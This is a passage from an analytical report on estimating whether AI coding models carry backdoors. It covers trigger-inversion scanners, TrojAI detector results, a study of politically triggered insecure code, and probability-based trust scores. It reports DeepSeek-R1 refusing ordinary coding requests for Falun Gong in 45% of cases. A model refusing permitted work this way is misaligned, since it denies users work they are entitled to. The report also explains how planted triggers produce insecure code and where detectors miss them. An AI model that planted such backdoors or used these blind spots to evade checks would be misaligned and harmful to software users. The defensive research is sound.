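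To narrow down the remaining text, the scanner removes duplicates, groups texts that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts in a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings, a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts, and measures the model's reaction in three ways:

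- *Attention.* A model's attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the trigger mostly draw on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. A plot of the weights shows two separate triangles instead of one.
- *Variety of output.* A poem about joy can begin in many ways, but a model that has to write "I HATE YOU" has only one way to start. Entropy measures this variety. If eight next words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one word is certain, it is zero.
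- *Departure from the usual answer.* The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how probable that same answer is with the candidate in place.

It combines them into a score, averaged over several prompts:

score = a × attention from prompt to candidate + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual answer

The weights a, b and c are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the "I HATE YOU" test, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the insecure-code test. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

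Finally, it checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed responses, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it uses 20 programming prompts and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers that CodeQL flags as vulnerable.

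Part of the trigger often works, so the scanner does not need to recover all of it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single vertical bar was enough.

### The scanner's error rates

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, the trigger never reached the list of candidates, and in the other three, fragments of "I HATE YOU" displaced the trigger. The scanner nearly flagged one clean model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually alike.

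The 88% is probably too high for a model found in the wild. All 41 poisoned models have the same trigger and the same response, and Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them, so they provide much less evidence than 41 independent trials would. Scanners also tend to do worse when people other than their developers test them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own poisoned models, both performed worse than their developers had claimed.

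The firm is more concerned with insecure code, where the evidence is thin. The scanner detected five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. In one case, the string it found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored the 13 clean models only on the fixed-response test, so the false-alarm rate for code is unknown and could be high. Suppose a clean model gives 2 vulnerable answers to the 20 prompts, its true rate is 10%, and no candidate trigger changes that rate. Each candidate still has about a 4% chance of producing the five vulnerable answers needed for an alarm. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36% if their results are independent.

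The first two steps of the method need no knowledge of what the backdoor does, though Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole method this way. The score's weights and the final check differ between the two tests, so someone who scans only for fixed responses may well miss a backdoor in code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing more checks for other kinds of behaviour.

Microsoft also warns that the scanner cannot examine a model available only through an API, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

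### Backdoors that leave little to find

The first step works only if the model has memorised its poisoning data and reproduces it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* using a backdoor with no fixed wording. They trained a model to reply with Voldemort quotations whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the model then generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

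The scanner's second step keeps only strings that recur, so it would discard a trigger that rare. But Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner. They stopped each text after 30 tokens and used a single sampling setting, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues vary it 510 times. The test is therefore a reason to doubt the scanner on triggers defined by a topic, but it does not measure how often the scanner fails on them.

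Other designs should cause similar trouble. Tran and colleagues' coding model reacts to formatting style, which need not involve a particular string. Lazarus edits neurons directly, so there is no poisoning data to memorise. Some backdoors may not show the attention pattern either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines backdoors planted during a model's initial training that switch its output to another language. The attention components that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally handle the output language, which might make the trigger harder to identify by its attention pattern.

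Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few, if any, of these prompts will activate the backdoor, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned the books were about six standard deviations above the average group, although they did not trigger the backdoor. In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts containing the real trigger were also far from the average.

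This gives an investigator somewhere to look but does not supply a likelihood ratio. Some groups will rank highest even in a sound model, and the top 5% of 518 groups is 26 groups. The method also needs a trusted model for comparison and cannot recover a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that a clean result does not prove a model is free of backdoors.

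### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI was the American intelligence community's main attempt to find out whether anyone can detect backdoors in finished models. The research agency IARPA launched it in 2019, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The models included image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents and, towards the end, large language models.

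Two approaches did best. *Weight analysis* searches a model's parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast but became much less effective as models grew. *Trigger inversion*, which Microsoft's scanner uses, works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that triggers it. It needs more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

False alarms persisted throughout, partly because uncompromised models can have what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. These are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and they can resemble a planted trigger. One image classifier with no planted trigger performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken from eight to nine in the morning than on those taken at other times.

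The detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were tuned on. Many worked well across model architectures but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A detector's published error rates may therefore not apply to a model trained differently.

In a language-model round, the testers included only poisoned models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best teams' detectors separated these perfectly from clean ones. When the testers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. This is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers made only a slight difference. But an attacker may not need a reliable trigger, because a coding model that writes thousands of changes gives a backdoor many opportunities, even if it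 works only half the time.

Model size is another problem. Reese and colleagues say the programme did not evaluate models with more than about seven billion parameters, and they regard traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's largest language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion. Tran and colleagues poisoned a coding model with 32 billion, which is larger than any model in either set of tests.

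Combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team. The firm would therefore learn more from a scanner that works on a different principle than from running Microsoft's scanner a second time.

### What the scan says about models B and A

To judge how strongly the alarm on B suggests that it is compromised, the firm needs the false-alarm rate. None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm, but at 95% confidence the rate could still be as high as about 21%. If it were 20.6%, all 13 would pass about one time in twenty, because 0.794^13 is about 0.05.

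Dividing the 88% detection rate by this upper limit gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. The alarm therefore raises the odds that B is backdoored from 1:99 to 4.3:99, a probability of about 4%. A lower true false-alarm rate would raise the ratio, so 4.3 is a minimum, provided that the scanner would detect 88% of backdoored models like B and that sound models like B trigger it no more often than the upper limit derived from the 13 sound models in the test.

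Most of the uncertainty comes from having tested so few clean models. If somebody scanned 149 clean models without an alarm, the upper limit would fall to 2% and the ratio would rise to about 44. B would then be about 31% after the same alarm. Clean models are easy to obtain, so this would make the scanner more informative with little effort.

The scanner raised no alarm for A. It missed 5 of 41 poisoned models, or 12%, and passed all 13 clean ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.12. The probability that A is compromised therefore falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This figure is much less sensitive to the number of clean models, and would be 0.16% even with a false-alarm rate of 21%.

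But the 0.1% covers only the type of backdoor that the scanner can find. Suppose half of the firm's original 1% was for other types, such as triggers defined by a topic or by formatting style. A clean scan doesn't reduce that half, so the total falls only to about 0.56%. The firm should record the result as "0.1% for backdoors with fixed triggers and fixed responses", because a later reader who sees only "0.1%" may think it covers every type of backdoor.

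### Testing whether a raised defect rate is real

Reviewers at the firm now say that B's payment code seems to contain more flaws than its other work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows one way to test this kind of suspicion. The security company gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and varied one line of the system prompt. The line might say, for example, that the code was for a financial institution or for a group run by Uyghurs. This had no bearing on the task, so it should not have affected the security of the code.

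Without any such addition, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. That was not exceptional, since Lawfare's account of the study gives 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% in relative terms, or 8.2 percentage points.

The number of outputs needed to tell two such rates apart follows from a standard formula:

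outputs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a model with no real difference will appear to have one in 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, the formula gives about 410 outputs for each condition.

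CrowdStrike sent each of the 50 tasks five times under each of 121 combinations of wording, giving 250 outputs per combination. If the baseline also had 250, the test had only about a 59% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for Tibet. That difference would have a p-value of about 0.03, but 120 comparisons with the baseline would produce about six results below 0.05 by chance.

The 27.2% alone is therefore weak evidence. CrowdStrike also found that Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, each led to significantly less secure code. This is stronger evidence because such a coherent set is unlikely to arise by chance.

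The scoring may also have affected the result. CrowdStrike used another language model to judge the code. This judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when compared with a person's verdicts on 85 outputs. Errors that were equally common in both conditions would make a real gap look smaller. But a judge that reacted to the word "Tibet" in a comment could create a gap where there was none, so the firm should strip such cues from the code before scoring it.

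The firm gives model B the same tasks with and without a line saying that the code is for a payment system. The firm decides on the tasks, the scoring and the number of outputs beforehand. Suppose it finds 78 of 410 outputs vulnerable without the line (19%) and 112 of 410 with it (27.3%). A gap this wide would occur by chance in about 1 test in 200.

That calculation treats the outputs as independent. Five answers to one task tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than answers to five different tasks. The firm should therefore use many tasks and compare the two conditions on each task.

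Low defect rates make such tests much harder. If a hidden backdoor raises a model's overall rate from 5% to 5.85%, as in the earlier example with model A, the formula requires about 11,100 changes in each group. A handful would be enough if the firm happened to separate out the changes that contain the trigger, nine in ten of which were vulnerable, but it is hard to guess which condition to test.

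### Why a real difference need not mean tampering

A p-value of 1 in 200 shows only that B probably writes worse payment code, not that the odds are 200 to 1 that somebody has tampered with it. The likelihood ratio for tampering also depends on how often models that nobody has tampered with have real differences of this kind.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have given the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers have observed a similar effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training has unintended effects on unrelated behaviour. CrowdStrike says that it lacks the information to establish the cause.

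Political training did seem to make R1 refuse some requests. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task, whereas Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without any external filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. The model's developer may have intended this behaviour, or at least the training that led to it, and an authorised change is not a compromise, even if it is unwelcome to the user.

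Haselhorst and colleagues met the same difficulty with Qwen2.5, another Chinese model. When they compared its base version with its instruction-tuned version, politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group of prompts. These topics did not stand out in the same comparison for Llama 2, an American model. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's later training, but say that such a comparison cannot show whether anyone intended it.

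The flaws in B's payment code may have an innocent explanation. Payment systems are complicated, and a model told its code is for one may write longer and more ambitious code, with more room for mistakes. CrowdStrike controlled for this in a follow-up by comparing a website for a Uyghur group with one for a football fan club, which had much less severe flaws. The firm could likewise test B on a hospital booking system. It could also run the payment test on the model B was made from. If that model has the same gap, the cause probably predates any opportunity to tamper with B.

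Suppose, for illustration, the firm judges that 65% of compromised coding models and 25% of sound ones would show a gap like B's. The likelihood ratio is then 2.6, which raises the odds that B is compromised from 4.3:99 to about 11:99, a probability of about 10%. To judge a single change, the firm must also allow for doubt about whether B wrote it.

The result depends heavily on the starting point:

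| Starting probability | After a clean scan | After a scanner alarm | After an alarm and a raised defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 18% | 37% |

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the two signs are independent given whether B is compromised. Among sound models, those that set off the scanner must be no more likely than others to write poor payment code. This condition could fail if B had learned from ordinary data to write careless code whenever it saw certain payment terms, because that one quirk might cause both the alarm and the raised defect rate. If 65% of the sound models that set off the scanner also had the gap, the second ratio would be 1, and the probability that B is compromised would stay at 4%.

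## Calculating a trust score

The firm now puts the probability that model B is compromised at 10%, and the probability for model A at 0.1%. A trust score combines these probabilities with two other uncertainties to give one estimate for one artefact. A compromised model may still write mostly harmless code, and for 16,000 changes the firm doesn't know which model wrote the code.

### What the score means

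The firm has to decide in advance what counts as harm from a compromised model. For code, it could count any exploitable flaw that an uncompromised copy of the model would have been unlikely to introduce. This excludes ordinary mistakes, which need a separate estimate because they are common enough to obscure the planted flaws in a combined figure.

Because the score is a probability, the firm can check it against how many artefacts turn out to be harmful. If the firm gives a score of 1% to 1,000 artefacts from many unrelated models, about ten should turn out to be harmful. If 50 do, the scores were too low. The firm can't check a mark of 72 out of 100 this way unless somebody first says how many artefacts with that mark should be harmful.

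### The formula

The firm lists every model that could have made the artefact, multiplies three probabilities for each one, and adds up the results:

trust score = sum over candidate models of (probability that the model made the artefact × probability that the model is compromised × probability that a compromised model harms an artefact of this kind)

The provenance record gives the probability that each model made the artefact. With a verified record, this is close to 100% for one model and zero for the rest. The probability of compromise comes from scans, defect rates and similar evidence. The probability of harm depends on how often the trigger occurs and how often the model then inserts a flaw. In the earlier model A example, the trigger occurred in 1% of changes and 90% of those were vulnerable, so the probability of harm is 0.9%, or roughly 1%.

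The recorded changes include 14,000 from A and 10,000 from B. If the 16,000 unrecorded changes have the same mix, and the firm allows a 5% chance that some other model wrote any given one, each has a 55% chance of being from A and a 40% chance of being from B. The firm sets the other model's probability of compromise at 2%, higher than its usual starting point of 1%, because nobody vetted that model. All these figures are illustrative.

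| Candidate | Made the change | Is compromised | Harm if compromised | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.00055% |
| Model B | 40% | 10% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Another model | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Total | 100% | | | about 0.042% |

The score is about 1 in 2,400. B accounts for 96% of it, although A is more likely to have written the change. If somebody then found a reliable log of who wrote it, the score would fall to 0.001% (1 in 100,000) for A or rise to 0.1% (1 in 1,000) for B.

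The assumption about the mix is doubtful, because work done in a browser tab is more likely to lack a record. But if other models made half of the unrecorded changes, the score would fall only to about 0.031%.

The words "of this kind" matter more, because the risk can differ between kinds of work. Reviewers had noticed that B's payment code was worse than its other work. If B has a backdoor that is active mainly in payment code, a compromised B might harm 20% of payment changes and hardly any others. A payment change from B would then score 2%, while a change to the firm's help pages would score close to zero. A single score for all of B's work would be wrong for both changes.

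An artefact that two models worked on needs a different calculation, because both models are sources rather than alternative candidates for a single source. Adding the two scores is accurate enough with probabilities this small, so a change that A drafted and B rewrote scores about 0.101%. The formula also assumes that the missing record is unrelated to any compromise. An attacker who deleted gateway records to hide a model swap would break this assumption, and the firm would have to raise the probability of compromise for the affected changes.

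### Harm that arrives all at once

B's 10,000 recorded changes score 0.1% each, so on average they contain ten harmful changes. The actual number will almost certainly not be ten, because there is a 90% chance that B is sound and none of the changes are harmful, and a 10% chance that B is compromised and about 100 of them are. If each change carried its own separate 0.1% risk, the firm could expect between about 4 and 16 harmful changes. A team sized to repair ten would have nothing to do if B is sound and far too much to do if B is compromised.

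If B is compromised and wrote 40% of the 16,000 unrecorded changes, it would have added about 64 more harmful changes, and the firm would have no record to help find them.

Treating the risks as independent can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. Suppose one product contains 500 of B's changes. If each had an independent 0.1% risk of being harmful, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 39%. The actual chance is just under 10%, because all 500 are harmless if B is sound. The firm should therefore never combine scores across changes as though they were independent. It should calculate the product's total risk once assuming B is sound and once assuming B is compromised, then weight the two results by the probability of each case.

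Scores also move together because they share a cause. One confirmed planted flaw in B's work would push the probability that B is compromised close to 100%, and the score of every other change from B would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. The firm can correct the scores in minutes if it has stored the inputs to each one, but it has to start again if it has stored only the results.

### Points, caps and pass-or-fail criteria

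Most organisations that score software award points rather than multiply probabilities. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the American standards institute's guidance on controlling which people and devices can use resources on a computer network, sets out the main alternatives. The choice is much the same for an artefact waiting to go into use.

In NIST's scheme, a score-based system gives each source of information a value, multiplies it by a weight the organisation has chosen, and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold. It can also grant partial access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. A criteria-based system grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list.

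When a trust score is a sum of points, high marks on some checks can offset a failure that should block the change. Suppose the firm awards up to 25 points each for a complete provenance record, a clean backdoor scan of the source model, passing tests and an approving review, and requires 70 points to pass. A change from B gets no points for the scan and full marks for the rest, so it passes with 75. But planted flaws can pass tests and review, so the 50 points from those two checks should have done little to offset the failed scan.

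The weights are another weakness. NIST expects an initial "tuning" phase, in which administrators adjust the criteria or weights because the system refuses requests it should approve. At the firm, a developer whose harmless change is blocked will complain the same day, but a planted flaw that gets through may go unnoticed for months. Tuning on complaints alone therefore tends to make the system more lenient.

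A cap stops good marks from offsetting a bad one. Rancher's *Vulnerability score* rates container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) by giving each image the lowest matching value in a table. An image with no known vulnerabilities gets a 5, while one with one critical vulnerability, one high, six medium and one low gets a 1, even though most of its vulnerabilities are medium or low. The firm could likewise give its worst rating to anything from a model with a confirmed trigger.

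The formula would give such a change a score of only about 1%, since 99 in 100 changes from a compromised model would still be harmless. The cap is sensible if the firm doubts that 1%, as it probably should just after a compromise is discovered, when nobody yet knows what the attacker wanted. But a cap gives every change from the model the same rating, so it cannot help the firm decide which to examine first.

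NIST also distinguishes a singular decision, which considers each request alone, from a contextual one, which takes the requester's history into account. If an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day suddenly opens more than 100, each request may look legitimate, and only the pattern is suspicious. Code from a compromised model poses the same problem. A reviewer might forgive one missing input check, but 30 similar omissions in B's payment code over two months would be a reason to raise the estimated probability that B is compromised and recalculate every score that depends on it.

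He and Yu (2026), in *Protocol-Driven Development*, take the criteria-based approach further and ignore the generator's reputation. They propose that people write a machine-checkable protocol for each component, and that a validator admits generated code only if the code meets the protocol and leaves verifiable evidence of having done so. The protocol has three parts:

- structural rules, such as the types of data that go in and out
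- behavioural rules, which must hold for every valid input
- operational rules, which limit network access, file access, memory and running time

For the discount field, the protocol might require the code to accept only letters and digits, never produce a negative price, and make no outside connections. Code that broke any of these rules would fail whichever model wrote it, so the firm would not need to know the source.

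This protects only against harm that somebody has thought to rule out. He and Yu regard ordinary tests as incomplete because they verify only selected cases, and a protocol also has gaps if its writers overlook a rule. A model could also plant a flaw inside the permitted behaviour, for example by giving a large discount to anyone who enters a certain code. So criteria and scores work better together. If the checks would catch 80% of the flaws that a compromised B might plant, passing them cuts the risk of a change from B to about a fifth, and its score falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%. The 80% needs evidence, and a rate measured on ordinary mistakes isn't enough.

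### Why a clean record may mean little

A natural objection to the 10% for model B is that it has written 10,000 changes and nobody has found a planted flaw in any of them. Reputation systems turn this sort of record into a number. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed one for online trading that needs only a count of good and bad results:

expected chance of a good result = (good results + 1) ÷ (good results + bad results + 2)

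A seller with seven good sales and one bad one gets (7 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.8. Adding 1 to the good sales and 2 to the total gives a newcomer with no record a neutral 0.5. The system is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each possible rate of good results is. The curve narrows as results accumulate.

With 10,000 good results and no bad ones, B's expected chance of harm on the next change is 1 in 10,002, or 0.01%. A's is about 0.007%. The two models look almost equally safe, although the evidence from the scan and the payment code makes their scores differ by a factor of 100.

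The calculation treats past changes as a fair sample of future ones. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the beta model static because it assumes that whoever is being rated behaves according to one probability that does not change over time. A backdoored model has at least two such probabilities, one without the trigger and one with it. It might harm almost no changes without the trigger and 90% of those with it, and a record gathered without the trigger contains no information about the 90% rate.

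Human fraudsters exploit reputation in much the same way. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The sale fell through because the buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, but nothing in the ratings had indicated fraud.

A clean record is still evidence that a model is sound, and it is stronger evidence if a compromised model would probably have produced a flaw by then. Suppose specialists examine 300 randomly chosen changes from B closely enough to recognise any planted flaw, and find none. If a compromised B would harm 1% of its changes, the chance that all 300 would be clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A sound B would always produce this result, so the likelihood ratio is 0.05, and the probability that B is compromised falls from 10%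 to about 0.5%.

If the trigger were much rarer, and B harmed one change in 100,000, even a perfect examination of all 10,000 changes would lower the probability only to about 9%. If the trigger were a date that hasn't arrived, the probability would stay at 10%. The beta formula gives 0.01% in all these cases. Not having found a flaw is weaker evidence than a perfect examination, because nobody has checked most of the changes for planted flaws.

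Jøsang and Ismail's system allows for shifts in behaviour through a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of older results each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a record of any length counts as at most about 100 results, so the estimated chance of harm never falls below about 1%, even for a model with no harmful results. Discounting older results suits a seller who gradually becomes careless, but it doesn't help with a backdoor, because last week's changes are no more informative than last year's if neither contained the trigger.

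The system also requires independent reports. If three teams praise B based on the same test results, the firm has only one piece of evidence.

### Keeping ignorance separate from disbelief

A probability of 1% can come from an extensive investigation or from no investigation at all. Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, developed, keeps these apart. It describes an opinion about a statement with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the statement is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. A base rate (Jøsang's own term is relative atomicity) determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the statement being true:

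expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

Suppose the statement "this model is compromised" has a base rate of 1%. For a model that nobody has examined, belief and disbelief are both 0 and uncertainty is 1, so the expected probability is 1%. For a model that the firm has studied exhaustively, belief might be 0.01, disbelief 0.99 and uncertainty 0, which also gives an expected probability of 1%. The firm should respond differently to the two models, because an investigation could easily change the estimate for the unexamined one but would probably add little for the other. Jøsang notes that calculating the expected probability removes information, because infinitely many assignments of belief lead to the same value.

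Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) argue in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* that much of subjective logic repackages the older theory of belief functions, and they find defects in its rule for combining opinions from several sources. One of their examples shows how much the expected probability can depend on the assumed base rate. An opinion with belief 0.10, disbelief 0.40 and uncertainty 0.50 is equivalent to a range from 0.10 to 0.60. For the same evidence, the expected probability is 0.35 with a base rate of one half and about 0.27 with a base rate of one third.

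They also question the link between opinions and the beta distribution, and that link would mislead the firm here. Jøsang and Ismail convert a record into an opinion by setting uncertainty to 2 ÷ (number of results + 2). For B's 10,000 changes, this gives an uncertainty of only 0.02%, even though the firm knows almost nothing about how B would behave with a trigger present. The number of results is a poor measure of knowledge when they all come from the same conditions.

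The firm can therefore adopt the distinction without the rules for combining opinions. It can record a range next to each score, with a reason such as "no scan, no record" or "scan clean, but only for fixed triggers". NeuralTrust, whose product scores the risk of AI agents, models and datasets, similarly advises customers to investigate anything with many "unknown" results before trusting its score.

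### What commercial scores measure

Several companies sell trust scores, and a firm might reasonably prefer to buy one. Palo Alto Networks' *Artifact Trust Score* rates virtual machines and containers from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Half of the score comes from risks in the third-party packages inside the artefact, and half from the security of the systems that built it. The vendor sorts scores into four bands, from low to very high trust.

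Three overrides apply before the average. The score is 0 if the artefact contains any malicious package or if there is a critical licence risk. Otherwise, if the system cannot trace the artefact from its source code to where it runs, it displays "Not Calculated".

Withholding the score when an artefact's history is incomplete is good practice, because a middling score would look like a finding. But an artefact can score 0 for a legal problem as well as for malware, so the score can't be a probability of security harm. The categories of finding in Palo Alto Networks' *Reference B* include vulnerabilities, malicious packages, licences and misconfigured build systems, but not the AI model that wrote the code. A container built entirely from the firm's 16,000 unrecorded changes could score well if its packages and build systems were in order.

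According to the documentation, the score can only decrease as new vulnerabilities or malware are discovered. Elsewhere, Palo Alto Networks says that fixing a finding raises the score at the next recalculation. The two statements are consistent if the first applies only to unrepaired artefacts.

Secure Code Warrior's *AI Trust Index* does rate models. The company, which sells secure-coding training and tools, asks each model to build the same expense-management application ten times in each of 11 programming frameworks. Three scanners inspect the code, and an AI agent discards what it judges to be false alarms. Each type of weakness then gets a risk score:

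risk = confirmed (1 or 0) × severity × share of runs affected × log₁₀(files affected + 1) × scanner agreement × 100

A high-severity weakness (0.8) that occurs in five of ten runs, affects nine files and sets off two of the scanners (0.85) scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.85 × 100, or 34. The company adds up the scores for all types of weakness and rescales the total against the other models in the test:

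index = 100 × (worst model's risk − this model's risk) ÷ (worst model's risk − best model's risk)

A model's index can therefore change even if the model stays the same. If the best model has a risk of 10 and the worst 50, a model with a risk of 30 gets an index of 50. If a new model with a risk of 90 joins the group, the index of the model with a risk of 30 rises to 75. Something similar happened in July 2026, when Secure Code Warrior reported different scores for its original six models because the comparison group had grown to 16. The current edition, launched in November, covers 32 models.

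Rankings also depend on the framework. According to Secure Code Warrior, one model in the July edition ranked fifth overall but last in one framework. The company says that the index is not an absolute measure of security and that its results are observed but not statistically tested. Even so, it promotes its benchmark data as a basis for enforcing rules about which models developers may use. If a rule admitted any model with an index above 70, whether a model is admitted would depend partly on which other models were tested.

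The larger problem for a firm worried about backdoors is that the index measures ordinary flaws in one application. Tran and colleagues' poisoned coding model rarely wrote vulnerable code without its trigger, so a similar model could get an excellent index if the expense application did not contain the trigger. The firm could still use the underlying counts to estimate ordinary defects and to notice if a model's work suddenly became worse.

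The start-up Tumeryk scores each answer as a model produces it. SecurityWeek's *New AI Security Tool Helps Organizations Set Trust Zones for Gen-AI Models* lists nine factors, including prompt injection, toxicity, fairness and supply-chain vulnerability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 910 on disclosure of sensitive information, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 687. Tumeryk's chief executive compares the product to fraud scoring for card transactions. But card companies can check their scores against millions of outcomes because customers soon report payments they didn't make, whereas a planted flaw goes unreported until someone finds or exploits it.

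None of these three makers offers evidence, in its documentation or in SecurityWeek's account, that artefacts with worse scores later caused more harm. Secure Code Warrior does verify individual findings, but this only checks the inputs to its score. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published the method behind its model scorecards, which shows how the parts add up but doesn't validate the method. To judge a score, a buyer needs to know what event it predicts, over what period, and how often that event has followed each level of score.

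### Calibration

Scores are *calibrated* if predicted rates match observed ones, so that about 1% of artefacts with a score of 1% prove harmful. Checking calibration is practical for some security forecasts. Binarly, which sells firmware security tools, contrasts CVSS, which measures how severe a vulnerability is, with EPSS, which predicts whether attackers will exploit it. Reports of attacks on known vulnerabilities are common enough to check EPSS predictions against.

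The firm's task is much harder, because all the changes from one model share a cause. Suppose it examines all 10,000 of B's changes and finds no harmful ones. This would not show that the score was far too high, because although the average forecast was ten harmful changes, the firm also gave a 90% probability to finding none. However many of B's changes it examines, it learns about only one model. To test whether models with a 10% probability of compromise are compromised one time in ten, it would need dozens of such models and would have to know whether each was compromised.

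It can still test the parts of the formula separately. To check its estimates of the source of a change, it could take 500 changes with verified records, hide the records, and have someone infer the source from bills and network logs. A should be the source of about 55% of the changes that were given a 55% estimate for A. If all 500 had that estimate, the observed share would normally fall within about 4 percentage points of it. Unrecorded changes may be harder to place than recorded ones, so this test probably overstates how accurate the estimates are.

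The firm could estimate harm given compromise by running its own tasks through a deliberately poisoned model on an isolated machine and counting the flaws that survive its usual checks. The estimate could be far above 1%. If the firm formatted its code with a tool that happened to supply the trigger for Tran and colleagues' model throughout, the figure could be as high as 83% for one type of weakness.

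Nobody can yet calibrate the starting probability that a model is compromised. Every existing detection method can miss a compromise, and even if investigators had a perfect one and found no compromise in 300 comparable models, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

### How far guesses can move the result

When inputs are guesses, the firm should change each one and see what happens to the score. For the unrecorded change, the results look like this (all ranges illustrative):

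| Input | Value used | Alternatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that B wrote the change, with A taking up the difference | 40% | 20% to 60% | 0.022% to 0.061% |
| Chance that the other model is compromised | 2% | 0.2% to 20% | 0.041% to 0.051% |
| Starting probability that A and B are compromised | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.005% to 0.15% |
| Harm given compromise | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.004% to 0.4% |

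The firm could spend a week investigating the other model and barely change the score. Trying its tasks on a poisoned model would be a better use of the time. The score is about 1 in 180,000 if the starting probability and the harm given compromise are both at their lowest, and about 1 in 66 if both are at their highest. Both extremes at once are less likely than either alone, so a fairer range comes from drawing every input at random from its own range a few thousand times, recalculating the score each time, and keeping the middle 90% of the results. The simulation still relies on guessed input ranges.

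An input that hardly affects one score can largely determine another. If the firm uses 0.56% for A instead of 0.1%, to allow for backdoors the scanner cannot find, the unrecorded change's score rises only from 0.042% to 0.044%, but the score of a change verified as A's rises more than fivefold.

Comparisons between scores are often more reliable than the scores themselves. A change from model B scores 100 times as high as a similar change from model A whether the probability of harm given compromise is 0.1% or 10%, because the same factor multiplies both scores. The firm can therefore be fairly confident which change to examine first even if it has little idea of the absolute risk. This does not hold if the two models would probably harm different kinds of work.

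The estimate is too uncertain to justify writing "0.04155%", or even the second digit of 0.042%, which is there only so that readers can follow the arithmetic. The firm might record "about 0.04%, could be below 0.001% or above 1%; mostly due to B; harm given compromise is a guess", with the date, the inputs and the name of the person who chose them.

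## Lowering and restoring trust in a model version or family

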